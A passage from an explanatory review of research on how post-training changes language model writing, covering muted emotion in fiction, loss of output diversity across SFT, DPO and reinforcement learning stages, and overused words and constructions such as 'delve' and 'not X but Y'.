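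OLMo's continuations resemble the muted version. Warmth, which covers love, joy, gratitude and similar emotions, made up 5.6 percent of the final model's sentences and 6.4 percent of the authors'. The final model wrote slightly more sadness and fear than the authors. From SFT onward, warmth rose by only about one percentage point while neutral narration rose by ten. The study doesn't support the claim that tuning makes fiction "uplifting", if that means filling a story with positive emotion.

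It doesn't rule out uplifting endings either. The final model's *New Yorker* continuations average 43 sentences, so 5.6 percent is two or three warm sentences per story. One consoling last line in each would barely change that figure, and the classifier might not count such a line as warm. A sentence in which a fisherman understands what the sea has given him could get the label "realization", which belongs to the surprise and curiosity family.

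The setup may also have limited how cheerful OLMo's writing was. Its prompt included at least 40 percent of a human story and instructions to keep that story's tone. A prompt of only "Write a story" leaves the tone open, as the film study largely did for GPT-4. Nobody has yet compared the endings written by a base model and its tuned versions in the way the film study compared endings, which would test the complaint about happy endings much more directly.

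### Smoother steps and a narrower style

Li and colleagues also measured how unevenly a story moves between topics. They converted each sentence to an embedding, measured the distance between the embeddings of neighboring sentences, and divided the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. A story that stays on one subject for several sentences and then jumps to another scores higher than one that moves by the same amount with every sentence.

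For the *New Yorker* stories, unevenness was 8.0 percent below the human level for the base model, 15.1 percent below for the SFT version and 22.2 percent below for both the DPO and final versions. So more than a third of the final gap existed before post-training. The average step from sentence to sentence was slightly larger in the final model's text than in the human text, but the steps were more regular, so the model wasn't simply staying closer to the topic.

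Most of the difference between the human and model scores came from the order of the sentences. When the team shuffled the sentences in each continuation, the human score fell by 0.023, from 0.104, while the final model's fell by just 0.005, from 0.081. The human writers had arranged their sentences into stretches of slow and fast movement much more than the model had.

In one of the paper's examples, a human narrator is out drinking with friends when the story skips ahead with no transition, "Election day is finally here, my friends." OLMo's continuation of the same opening stays with the drinks, and the group plans a street dance with a sound system. The team picked its examples to illustrate the pattern, so they don't show how often it occurs, but this kind of jump is easy to recognize in human fiction.

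The third measure was how much style varies from story to story. The team used an embedding model trained to respond to style rather than content, computed an average embedding for each continuation, and measured how widely these averages spread. Relative to a human spread of 1, the spread was 6.03 for the base model, 0.84 for the SFT version, 0.49 for the DPO version and 0.52 for the final version.

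The prompt caused most of the large drop after the base model. In the test that used a recalculated scale, adding the plain-text instruction was enough to reduce the base model's spread from 3.02 to 0.70. The drop from SFT to DPO is more convincing because both versions had the same prompt.

To answer the objection that one model's style shouldn't be compared with that of many different authors, Li and colleagues compared the five continuations that each version of the model wrote from the same opening. The stylistic spread among these continuations was 0.83 times the base model's for SFT, but only 0.37 times for DPO and 0.43 times for the final version. Tuning had narrowed the model's style relative to its own earlier output.

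The three sources of stories also became hard to tell apart. When people wrote the endings, conflict and surprise together ranged from 23 percent of sentences on StoryStar to 41 percent in *The New Yorker*. When the final model wrote them, the range was only 17 to 21 percent. A user who gives the model an angry, restless opening will therefore tend to get much the same calm prose as everyone else.

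### Is this just good editing?

Li and colleagues raise an objection to their own argument and give two replies. The objection is that post-training may do to a base model's uneven writing what an editor would do, which is to remove melodrama, smooth out awkward jumps and make the style consistent. The result would then look flat only to readers who miss the unevenness.

The paper claims that tuning overshoots, leaving the final model farther from human emotion than the base model was, on the muted side. Its figures show this only for neutral sentences, where the final model is 16.4 percentage points above the *New Yorker* authors and the base model was 15.5 below. For conflict, the final model is about 12 points below the human level and the base model was about 27 above. Tuning does take the model past the human level, but for conflict and surprise the final model is still closer to that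 level than the base model was.

The overshoot is also much weaker in other model families. The team compared base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B on all three sources. Tuning lowered the combined share of conflict and surprise in all nine comparisons, which is good evidence that OLMo is not a special case. But the tuned models ended up within about two points of the human level for the *New Yorker* stories and above it for the amateur ones, so the drop could be defended as editing. Tuning also evened out topic shifts, which is harder to defend because all three families started at or below the human level in most comparisons and tuning pushed them further down.

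The team's other reply is that *The New Yorker*'s stories are professionally edited, and tuning moves the model away from them. OLMo's stylistic distance from the magazine rose from 0.25 for the base model to 0.52 for the final one. Over the same training, the model moved closer to the amateur stories, and its distance from the workshop stories fell from 0.09 to 0.02. This is the better reply, though a magazine's style depends on which authors it accepts as well as on how its editors change their work. The base model also scored closer to the magazine partly because its style was so scattered that it overlapped with almost everything.

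So tuning seems to tidy the prose, but also to move it toward competent amateur fiction. That may be what many users want. Li and colleagues did not survey readers, and they don't claim that the flatter continuations are worse.

Polishing the sentences also does little to change the kind of story a model tells. Russell and colleagues had Gemini rewrite 278 of its own stories to remove clichés, redundant explanation and purple prose, with edits by professional writers as examples. They could still be separated from human stories almost as well as before by a classifier that used no stylistic features, only narrative choices such as having the narrator explain the moral. Its score fell from 95.5 to 93.9 out of 100.

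The team could follow the changes stage by stage only in OLMo. Its DPO stage halved surprise and curiosity, but the preference pairs came from models, so this doesn't show that human raters dislike surprises.

### Positive tone outside fiction

Model-written web pages are more cheerful than human ones. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English-language pages first archived between August 2022 and May 2025 and used a detector to find those written with AI. These had an average positive-sentiment score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for the rest. But people may use AI more for some kinds of page than others. If shops use it for product descriptions and angry customers write their own reviews, the AI text will be more cheerful even if the model doesn't tend to write cheerfully.

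*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) found a smaller change when it compared petitions from before and after the platform added an AI writing tool. The later petitions were modestly more positive and less neutral.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, avoided the problem of different subjects by comparing revisions of the same drafts. They had three chat models revise the original drafts of 86 essays about self-driving cars, which students had written and revised in 2021, before ChatGPT. The models increased positive words by 37 to 54 percent and negative words by 24 to 38 percent, while the students' own revisions typically changed either by less than 5 percent. This suggests that the models make essays more emotional in general, with a tilt toward the positive.

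The tilt can affect the argument. One student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku was asked only to correct the grammar, but it added "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages".

In another part of the study, people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. Those who relied heavily on a chatbot took a neutral position 69 percent more often than those without access to one. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so some of the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with. Their neutrality is still closer to OLMo's muted fiction than to cheerfulness.

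Abdulhai and colleagues also compared reviews of machine learning conference submissions that had one review by a person and another that a detector attributed to AI. The AI reviews gave scores about a point higher on average. An earlier survey, *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), reports that studies consistently find AI text more neutral in sentiment than human text but disagree about whether it is more positive or more negative.

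Few of these studies can isolate the effect of tuning. Two benchmarks from 2026 compare base and tuned models, though they measure optimistic judgments instead of cheerful prose. *OptimismBench* (2026) measured how far models' forecasts lean toward good outcomes. Tuning made all four Llama models more optimistic, by 15 to 41 percentage points, and all five Qwen models less optimistic, by 6 to 16 points. The Llama figures are less certain because the base versions often failed to answer in a usable format, but the Qwen results still show that tuning doesn't always make a model more optimistic.

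In *SoundnessBench* (2026), the base and tuned versions of a Qwen3.5 model judged research proposals. Both were far too generous. The base model caught 19.0 percent of the unsound proposals and the tuned model 19.2 percent. A harsher prompt made both reject a large majority of proposals. The base model then caught 98.7 percent of the unsound proposals but recognized only 3.4 percent of the sound ones, while the tuned model recognized 17.2 percent of the sound ones.

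## Which training stage loses the variety

Researchers have to measure a model after each stage of tuning to find which one reduces variety. Li and colleagues did this for fiction and found that style narrowed most clearly at the DPO stage. Researchers studying other tasks have attributed the loss to other stages, and the most detailed comparison so far suggests that much depends on the training data.

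### Summaries with and without a reward model

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, made the first controlled comparison. They trained Meta's LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts, first with SFT on the summaries that came with the posts and then with RLHF. Their reward model learned from about 64,000 human choices that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, so the study tests the effect of training on real human preferences, which can't be tested with Olmo 3's preference data.

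They also tried best-of-N sampling, which leaves the SFT model unchanged. The model writes 16 summaries of a post, and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. This is a useful control because if RLHF narrows the output and best-of-N doesn't, the reward model's scoring can't be the whole explanation.

Kirk and colleagues measured two kinds of diversity. For per-input diversity, the model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts, and they compared the summaries of the same post. For across-input diversity, they took one summary of each post and compared those. A model that uses the same template for every summary would score low on across-input diversity.

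Summaries of the same post were much less diverse after RLHF than after SFT, both in distinct word sequences and in the distance between embeddings. RLHF also reduced diversity across summaries of different posts, but far less. Best-of-N summaries were at least as diverse across posts as SFT's, so the reward model's choices alone don't explain that smaller drop. A third measure, how often the summaries contradicted or implied each other, showed no meaningful difference between the methods.

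The team also raised the KL penalty, which should keep the RLHF model closer to the more varied SFT model. The summaries got worse, as expected, but they also became less varied. The formula for the RLHF optimum doesn't predict this, which suggests that training hadn't reached that optimum.

GPT-4 judged the RLHF model's summaries better than the SFT model's. In a separate test, the RLHF model also did better on an unfamiliar task, following instructions with several steps. Kirk and colleagues therefore describe a tradeoff between variety and the ability to handle new inputs.

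The diversity results cover only summaries, where a loss of variety matters little to the reader. Initial tests on general instructions found no meaningful differences, possibly because the diversity measures work best on short texts. The comparison also starts from the SFT model, so it can't measure how much variety SFT had already removed.

### Stories, reasoning and rock paper scissors

O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, distinguished variety in the next token from variety in whole outputs. SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently, so measuring only one could lead researchers to attribute the loss of variety to the wrong stage.

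*Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) examined the variety of stories written by five small models, including two generations of OLMo. Each model wrote 50 stories for each of 53 prompts from Reddit's writing forum. Every story began with the first 20 tokens of a different human story, because base models often fail to write a story without such help. Tuning reduced variety in all five models. In the OLMo models, SFT and DPO both reduced it, DPO more strongly, and RLVR changed little.

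Peeperkorn and colleagues attribute the drop in variety at DPO to human preferences. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because it compared checkpoints without varying the source of the preferences.

They also found that the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, made the tuned models' stories more alike. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) also attribute some of the collapse to chat templates. A base model normally works without a template, so part of the difference between it and a chat model may come from the prompt format.

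In *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) attribute the loss of variety on reasoning problems to SFT. As SFT made a model's first attempt at a problem more reliable, the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed fell quickly. Reinforcement learning afterwards didn't restore it.

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) had models play rock paper scissors and hide-and-seek, games in which a predictable player loses. The opponent was a program that had access to the model's probability for each move and always countered the most likely one. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost, for Llama 3.1 70B and three stages of the Tülu 3 recipe.

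| Version | Rock paper scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| After SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| After DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | −33.6 | −33.6 |

The score fell twice as far at DPO as at SFT in rock paper scissors, but it fell further at SFT in hide-and-seek. The 8B models show the same pattern. So the stage that looks most harmful depends on the game, even with one set of checkpoints and one opponent.

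West and Potts also held small poetry contests, with five four-line poems from each of three models on topics such as coffee and sleep. People judged a poem by the base model the most original in all four contests, but never the most pleasant. The coffee poem they found most original described neurotransmitters that "go insane", while they preferred a tuned model's poem that called coffee "a soothing friend". Preference correlated weakly with pleasantness (0.34) and had almost no correlation with originality (−0.08). With so few poems, these results are only suggestive, but they are what we would expect if training on preferences favors pleasant writing over original writing.

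### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, start from the disagreement between these studies. They suspected that earlier work had confused the training method with the data developers happened to use with it. They compared branches of Olmo 3 that share a base model and the same kinds of training but differ in their data.

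The 13 tested checkpoints each have 7 billion parameters. One is the base model. Three come from Think, a branch that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and three from Instruct, the conversational branch. Both branches went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The other six come from RL-Zero, which applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

Each checkpoint gave 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, usually with 500 prompts per task. The tasks range from arithmetic and programming to news summaries, stories and questions about contested values. For Think, the team compared only the final answers, not the reasoning. The table shows how the average distance between embeddings changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's average distance.

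| Branch | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct end up with about a third of the base model's variety, but they lose it at different stages. By the Vendi score, averaged over the tasks, 16 answers from the base model counted as about 3.4 different ones, and 16 from either finished model counted as about 1.8.

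Karouzos and colleagues sampled all the models at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. The lower setting made the base model's answers 11 percent less varied, a small drop compared with the losses in the table. They measured this effect only for the base model, so the gap between base and tuned models at higher temperatures is unknown.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks:

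| Task | Think, SFT | Think, DPO | Instruct, SFT | Instruct, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | −56 | −6 | −49 | −9 |
| Contested values | −75 | −3 | −65 | −11 |
| Hard requests from real users | −52 | −2 | −61 | −2 |
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | −70 | −8 | −20 | −53 |
| Algebra | −63 | +5 | −10 | −42 |
| Questions about misconceptions | −66 | −13 | −8 | −48 |

For stories and opinions, which matter most for complaints about chatbots, even Instruct lost far more variety at SFT than at DPO. The paper describes Instruct as the branch that collapses at DPO, which fits the results for summaries, algebra and misconceptions. Peeperkorn and colleagues attributed the loss in stories from the same Reddit forum to DPO, but they used older OLMo models with different training data and added human openings, so both results can be right.

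RL-Zero's 93 percent doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless to variety. These models kept all their variety in stories, but their stories beat the base model's only about half the time, so the training had hardly affected how they wrote fiction. Some of the variants changed more on a set of general instructions, and three of the six lost roughly half their variety there. RL-Zero models are also much weaker, solving 50 to 61 percent of grade-school math problems on the first try, compared with 80 percent for Instruct and 93 percent for Think.

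### The same method with different data

SFT teaches a model to match its examples, so if the examples lack variety, the model's answers will too. Think learned from about 2.3 million examples written by two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. If both tend to answer a question about capital punishment by listing the same arguments in the same order, Think will learn to do the same. Instruct's 2.2 million examples came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models.

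The results of Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, support this explanation. They varied the sources of model-written fine-tuning data and found that diverse sources can preserve more of the breadth of a model's output.

Think and Instruct are harder to compare because Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, so its 38 percent loss is the net result of two rounds of SFT. Think's round cut variety to 38 percent of the base model's, and Instruct's round raised it to 62 percent. DPO then lowered it to 39 percent and reinforcement learning to 34 percent.

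On this view, SFT on broader data added variety to a model that had become narrow. But nobody knows how much variety Instruct would have kept if it had started from the base model. It might have kept more than 62 percent, since training on Think's examples would not have narrowed it first.

The losses at DPO are harder to explain. DPO removed about 37 percent of the variety that Instruct still had but only about 11 percent of Think's, so Think didn't lose less only because it had less variety left. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that once a model has become narrow, the winning and losing answers both resemble what it already writes, which leaves DPO little to change. But many of the pairs came from Qwen models, so they may not have resembled Olmo's own answers. The two branches also trained on different pairs. Instruct's included longer conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. Training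 each branch on the other's pairs would show whether the data or the starting model mattered more.

Reinforcement learning slightly increased Think's variety and slightly reduced Instruct's. The team suspects that Think's variety was already so low that it could only rise, especially since Olmo's reinforcement learning has no KL penalty to keep a model near its starting point.

Another reason not to attribute the SFT losses to imitation alone is that QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and the GPT models had all gone through post-training before they wrote the examples. Some of the variety that Olmo loses at SFT may have disappeared earlier, when other companies tuned those models on preferences. Text-davinci-002 may have picked up its habits in a similar way.

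The Think models reason before they answer, which could also have made their answers alike, whatever their training data. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by making the models answer directly. They report that variety did not recover on any task, and it rose very little for stories and contested values, but their figures show an exception for summaries. On Reddit posts, the finished Think model's variety score rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also became much worse, with their win rate against the reference summaries falling from 38.2 to 12.5 percent, so the added variety may consist largely of bad summaries.

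### More varied wording, less varied content

The embedding score fell by well over half between the base model and the finished models, but the score for distinct word sequences usually held steady or rose. For Think's stories, the embedding score fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while the score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

These results are compatible because a model can write 16 stories that share no sentences but all follow the same plot, as with the rainy Sunday replies about bread.

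Part of the rise in varied wording may have occurred because the tuned model stopped repeating itself within each story. Base models often get stuck in loops at low temperatures, and a text that repeats one paragraph contains few distinct word sequences. The rise was especially large for stories and other long answers, where a base model has the most room to loop.

Embedding-based measures can miss repetition too. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* classified stories by their emotional arc and by how they open, and found less variety in both after tuning, even with training methods meant to preserve diversity. A model could therefore score well on the usual measures and still begin most of its stories the same way.

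Karouzos and colleagues also measured whether answers contradict each other, on a scale where 1 is neutral and scores above 1 mean that contradictions outnumber agreements. For questions about contested values, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Think's answers were similar in content but still disagreed somewhat, though the team can't say whether that reflects several points of view or inconsistency.

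### Better stories, but fewer kinds

The base model's 16 stories per prompt amounted to 6.9 different ones by the Vendi score, compared with about 2.6 for each of the finished models. Yet the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, picked the finished models' stories over the base model's in more than 97 percent of comparisons.

Most of the rise in win rate and most of the loss of variety had happened by the end of SFT. At that point, Instruct's stories won 93.1 percent of comparisons, and the effective number of different stories was 3.2. DPO and reinforcement learning raised the win rate to 97.3 percent and reduced the effective number to 2.6. A developer who looked only at the win rate would see improvement at every stage and miss the loss of variety.

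The judge is a language model, and Instruct had learned partly from GPT models, including GPT-4.1, so the judge could have favored a familiar style. But Think won just as often after learning from QwQ and DeepSeek, which suggests that familiarity wasn't the main reason for Instruct's wins. A bigger limitation is that the opponent was a base model, which tends to ramble and loop. Beating it 97 percent of the time isn't hard and doesn't show that people would enjoy the stories. The judge also compared stories in pairs, whereas someone who read all 16 might be less impressed by the last ten.

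### Removing wrong answers and narrowing the right ones

Some loss of variety is an improvement. The base model solves a grade-school math problem in roughly half of its 16 attempts and may make a different mistake each time it fails. Training that removes these mistakes also makes the answers more alike.

To separate a real loss of variety from the removal of wrong answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety twice on six tasks with checkable answers, first across all 16 answers to a question and then across only the correct ones. If variety still drops among the correct answers, the model has narrowed its choice of them; otherwise, tuning has mainly removed errors.

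| Task | Share of the drop that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Math (three tasks) | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programs from a description (HumanEval) | under 10% |

Tuning narrows the range of correct answers most on the task that most resembles ordinary chat. For example, a request for a letter of at least 300 words without commas has countless correct answers, and the tuned models use fewer of them.

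The shares depend on how they are calculated. Dividing the average drops in the paper's detailed results gives 62 percent rather than 38 for MBPP with the finished Instruct model, though IFEval still has the highest share and HumanEval the lowest. A question counts only if the model answered it correctly at least twice, so a weak model's score comes mostly from questions that are easy for it. This matters most for HumanEval, where the base model had few correct programs to compare.

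A common way to improve accuracy is to ask a model the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Narrowing makes this less useful, even when the answers are good. On the grade-school problems, the method raised the base model's accuracy from 56 to 80 percent but added only 0.4 points to Think's 93 percent, partly because Think had less room to improve. On questions about common misconceptions, it lowered Think's accuracy slightly, from 8.6 to 6.9 percent, because Think's most frequent answer was often the misconception itself.

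Stories can't be marked right or wrong, so this split can't show how much of the base model's lost variety was worth keeping. Peeperkorn and colleagues come closest to answering that by comparing the models' stories with human ones. After tuning, more of a model's stories resembled something a person had written, which means it produced less junk. But its stories also covered less of the range of human stories, so tuning had removed some good kinds of story along with the bad.

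## Overused words and sentence patterns: "delve" and "not X but Y"

Verbal tics are easier to measure than narrow plots because words are much easier to count than kinds of story. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, point out that a high count alone doesn't prove a tic, because the text may need the word. A model that writes "mitochondria" 900 times per million words may be writing about cells.

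Researchers therefore compare a tuned model with both human writing and its base model. Suppose people use a word 10 times per million words in a certain kind of text, the base model uses it 12 times, and the tuned model uses it 200 times. The human rate shows that the tuned model overuses the word, and the base model's rate shows that the habit came from post-training.

### "Delve" in scientific abstracts

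After ChatGPT's release, "delve" suddenly became much more common in scientific abstracts, along with words like "intricate" and "underscore". According to Wu and colleagues, Kobak and colleagues used such jumps in vocabulary across more than 15 million biomedical abstracts to estimate that at least 13.5 percent of those from 2024 were written with the help of a language model. The estimate can't show whether a particular abstract was written this way, and it doesn't explain why the models used these words so much.

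Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared the base and tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. They took 9,853 abstracts from 2020, cut each in half, and had both versions continue from the first half. Each version produced a little over two million words. The table shows uses per million words.

| Word | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
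| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 |
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

"Nuanced" became more than 80 times as common, but the base model's rate of 0.6 per million amounts to only one or two uses, so the exact multiple is unreliable. "Radar" appears because several of the abstracts were about radar and only the tuned model stayed on the subject.

The scientists' own second halves served as the human baseline. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of these more often than the scientists did. The list includes 28 of the 32 words that earlier studies had identified as overused by language models.

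This links the words to post-training, but the tuned Llama had been through supervised fine-tuning and safety training as well as DPO. Juzek and Ward consider preference tuning the most likely cause because nobody has shown that the other steps have this effect. That is a weak reason, since supervised fine-tuning can pass on words overused by whichever model wrote the examples. Running the same comparison on OLMo's checkpoints would help show which step is responsible.

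### Do raters prefer these words?

If preference tuning spread the words, raters should favor texts that contain them. To test this, Juzek and Ward had the tuned Llama write 500 short abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords. They threw out any that contained "delve" or 20 other notorious words, because readers had started to react against those. From the rest they chose 30 pairs of abstracts on the same subject and of about the same length, one with many of the words from their list and the other with few.

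They recruited 400 people, 90 percent of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. They then excluded almost half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 ratings. People chose the abstract with more of the listed words 52.4 percent of the time.

Tuning could turn even this tiny preference into a strong tendency. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 52.4 percent preference rate corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.1. At the RLHF optimum, that difference would multiply the favored abstract's probability relative to the other's by 2.6 if β is 0.1, and by about 120 if β is 0.02.

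It is less certain that the preference exists. The main test gave a p-value below 0.01, but it treats all the ratings as independent, even though each remaining participant supplied about 19. Juzek and Ward also ran a regression that allows for differences between participants and between pairs, but it tests whether the average differs from zero, when having no preference would give 0.5. Their average of 0.524 is only about 1.5 standard errors above 0.5, so by the usual standard the difference could be due to chance.

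"Nuanced", the word with the largest increase, also did badly. People chose the abstract with more of the listed words only 46.6 percent of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5 percent for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" may have stuck out, as "delve" does. People who rated answers before these words became notorious might have liked the words better, but the experiment can't test that.

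### "This is not a course. It is a journey"

Models also overuse whole sentence patterns. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) examines the pattern in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." This is epanorthosis, a figure from classical rhetoric in which a speaker goes back over a statement to correct or strengthen it. Cicero used it when he complained that Catiline was still alive, then corrected himself to say that Catiline was even coming into the Senate.

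Boggia had three Claude models write short texts in several genres and counted how often "not X, but Y", "not only X but Y" and "Not X. Y" appeared per 10,000 words.

| Genre | People | Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Informal answers to questions | 8.2 | 1.3 |

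The models used the figure about twice as often as people did in speeches and about a fifth as often in informal answers. Only these two differences were statistically significant, and neither would remain so after correcting for the seven genres tested. The model and human speeches are also poorly matched, since the human ones are by Lincoln, Jefferson and others of their eras.

The counting program may be a bigger problem. When Boggia checked an Italian version by hand, 82 percent of its hits in model text were real examples, but only 17 percent of its hits in human text were. People mostly used the same words for ordinary contrasts. Nobody has checked whether the English version has the same error rates. If it does, the models' rate would be about eleven times the human rate in speeches and about three quarters of the human rate in informal answers. The overuse in speeches would then be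 much greater than in the table, and most of the underuse in informal answers would disappear.

### Looking for the construction in the training stages

Boggia mainly blames RLHF, but didn't test a base model. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested base models in *Not X, but When*, which studies *bushi X, ershi Y*, the Mandarin equivalent of "not X but Y". Five commercial models used the construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as human writers. The researchers also gave the same prompts to 12 checkpoints from five open model families. The construction was more common in the SFT model than in the base model in all five families, and more common still after DPO in the two families with a DPO checkpoint.

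These increases are small. Ten of the 12 checkpoints used the construction at most about half as often as people did, even after tuning. In OLMo 2, the increase at SFT becomes a decrease when answers cut off by the length limit are excluded.

Peng and colleagues also searched the preference data for OLMo 2. The construction appeared in 253 winning answers and 200 losing ones, out of about 377,000 pairs. After they adjusted for length and for the share of Chinese text, no clear difference remained. The same was true of the data for Tülu 3, so these datasets don't explain the habit.

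A study of English found even less. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) counted "rather than", which rejects one option in favor of another in much the same way. They had Tülu 3 8B write research papers after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. The model used the phrase no more often after reinforcement learning than after SFT.

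Both teams found that the judges used in training reward the construction. Peng and colleagues took answers in which the correction served no purpose and reversed it to "Y, not X". Three of five reward models preferred the original order in 68 to 77 percent of the comparisons that weren't ties. In a commentary on Lionel Messi's World Cup title, the model wrote that Messi's triumph was not because he had finally won but because two decades of effort had brought him redemption. Nobody had claimed the first reason, and winning the title was itself the triumph. A language model acting as judge called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but still preferred it because it read "smoothly and passionately".

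Zamaraeva and colleagues report that raters in public preference datasets favor "rather than", as do open reward models. They suspect this happens because raters judge one answer at a time. Raters reward a phrase that makes a short answer sound careful, but they never see how tiresome it becomes over a whole paper.

Two of the researchers labeled 1,000 uses of "rather than" from papers in their field as annoying or not, without knowing the source of each. They found about one in ten of the 2026 uses annoying, and almost none of those from 2019. At those rates, about half of all 2026 papers would contain at least one use that annoys a given reader. But the two rarely agreed on which uses were annoying, so a developer couldn't simply filter out the bad ones.

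### Turning it down

Boggia tried several ways to reduce the "not X but Y" pattern in Italian, where models use it even more. The results are again counts per 10,000 words. The starting rates differ because the tests used different models and prompts.

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One-line instruction, speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 |
| One-line instruction, argumentative essays | 56.9 | 17.2 |
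| DPO on 570 pairs | 60.3 | 68.9 |
| SFT on 797 plain answers | 75.4 | 1.7 |
| Choosing the best of six answers | 59.9 | 20.9 |
| Having the model rewrite its answer | 59.9 | 0.0 |

Instructing Claude to write affirmatively and avoid such phrases brought its rate close to the human rate, which Boggia puts at about 14 for speeches and 12 for argument, though the figure for argument comes from a single eighteenth-century author. In promotional text, the instruction had a weaker effect that could be due to chance.

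DPO was the only method that failed. The model learned to rank the plain version above the emphatic one in the training pairs, but it didn't write more plainly. The successful SFT run used more examples and a larger adapter (a small set of extra weights added to the model), so this result doesn't show that DPO can't work.

Boggia wanted to match the human rate instead of removing the pattern, since a text sometimes needs a correction. One way to do this is to add the SFT adapter at partial strength. At three quarters of full strength, argumentative essays had 12.3 examples per 10,000 words, almost exactly the human rate. But the rate in speeches had already dropped to zero at half strength, and the rate in promotional text rose from 68.5 to 96.0 at a quarter, so each genre would need its own setting. Boggia also didn't measure whether the changed texts kept their meaning.

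### When a model rewrites your text

A model that edits a person's writing can also replace some of their style with its own. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, 2025) took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 scientific papers written before ChatGPT. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish them with instructions such as "rephrase" or "fix the grammar". They then scored the complexity of each text's writing and measured how much the scores varied.

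The variance fell by 21 to 50 percent, according to the paper's summary. If one author writes long sentences and another writes short ones, the rewritten versions are more likely to fall somewhere in between. The largest drop came when Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit stories. The detailed results are a little less uniform than the summary suggests. One significant reduction was only 18 percent, and the variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111 when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the scientific papers.

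Rewriting also made it harder to tell what kind of person had written a text. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers on other collections of texts to predict traits such as the author's age group, gender or politics. On the rewritten versions, the classifiers' average accuracy score fell by about 6 points, and they more often mistook the author for an older person or a Democrat.

The rewrites mostly kept the original content by the team's measure, with 87 percent of similarity scores between original and rewrite above 0.95. But that measure could easily miss a changed conclusion, like the one in the student's essay that Claude Haiku corrected.

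Outside the experiment, the variance of writing complexity also fell in Reddit stories, local news and scientific papers after ChatGPT's release. The variance in scientific papers had already been falling for years, so chat models can explain only part of that decline.

*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) found that measures of style which pick out fully AI-written text are much worse at separating AI-edited text from human writing. That finding is compatible with these results, because an edited essay can look human on its own even if a thousand edited essays are more alike than the originals were. Neither study compares base and tuned models, so neither can show whether tuning causes these effects.

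### Old tics fade and new ones grow

The em dash became as notorious as "delve". In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) measured its use in essays by twelve models. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per 1,000 words and Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, but the newer GPT-5.4 used only 1.4, and two Llama models used none. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2 and ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so even GPT-4.1 was within the human range.

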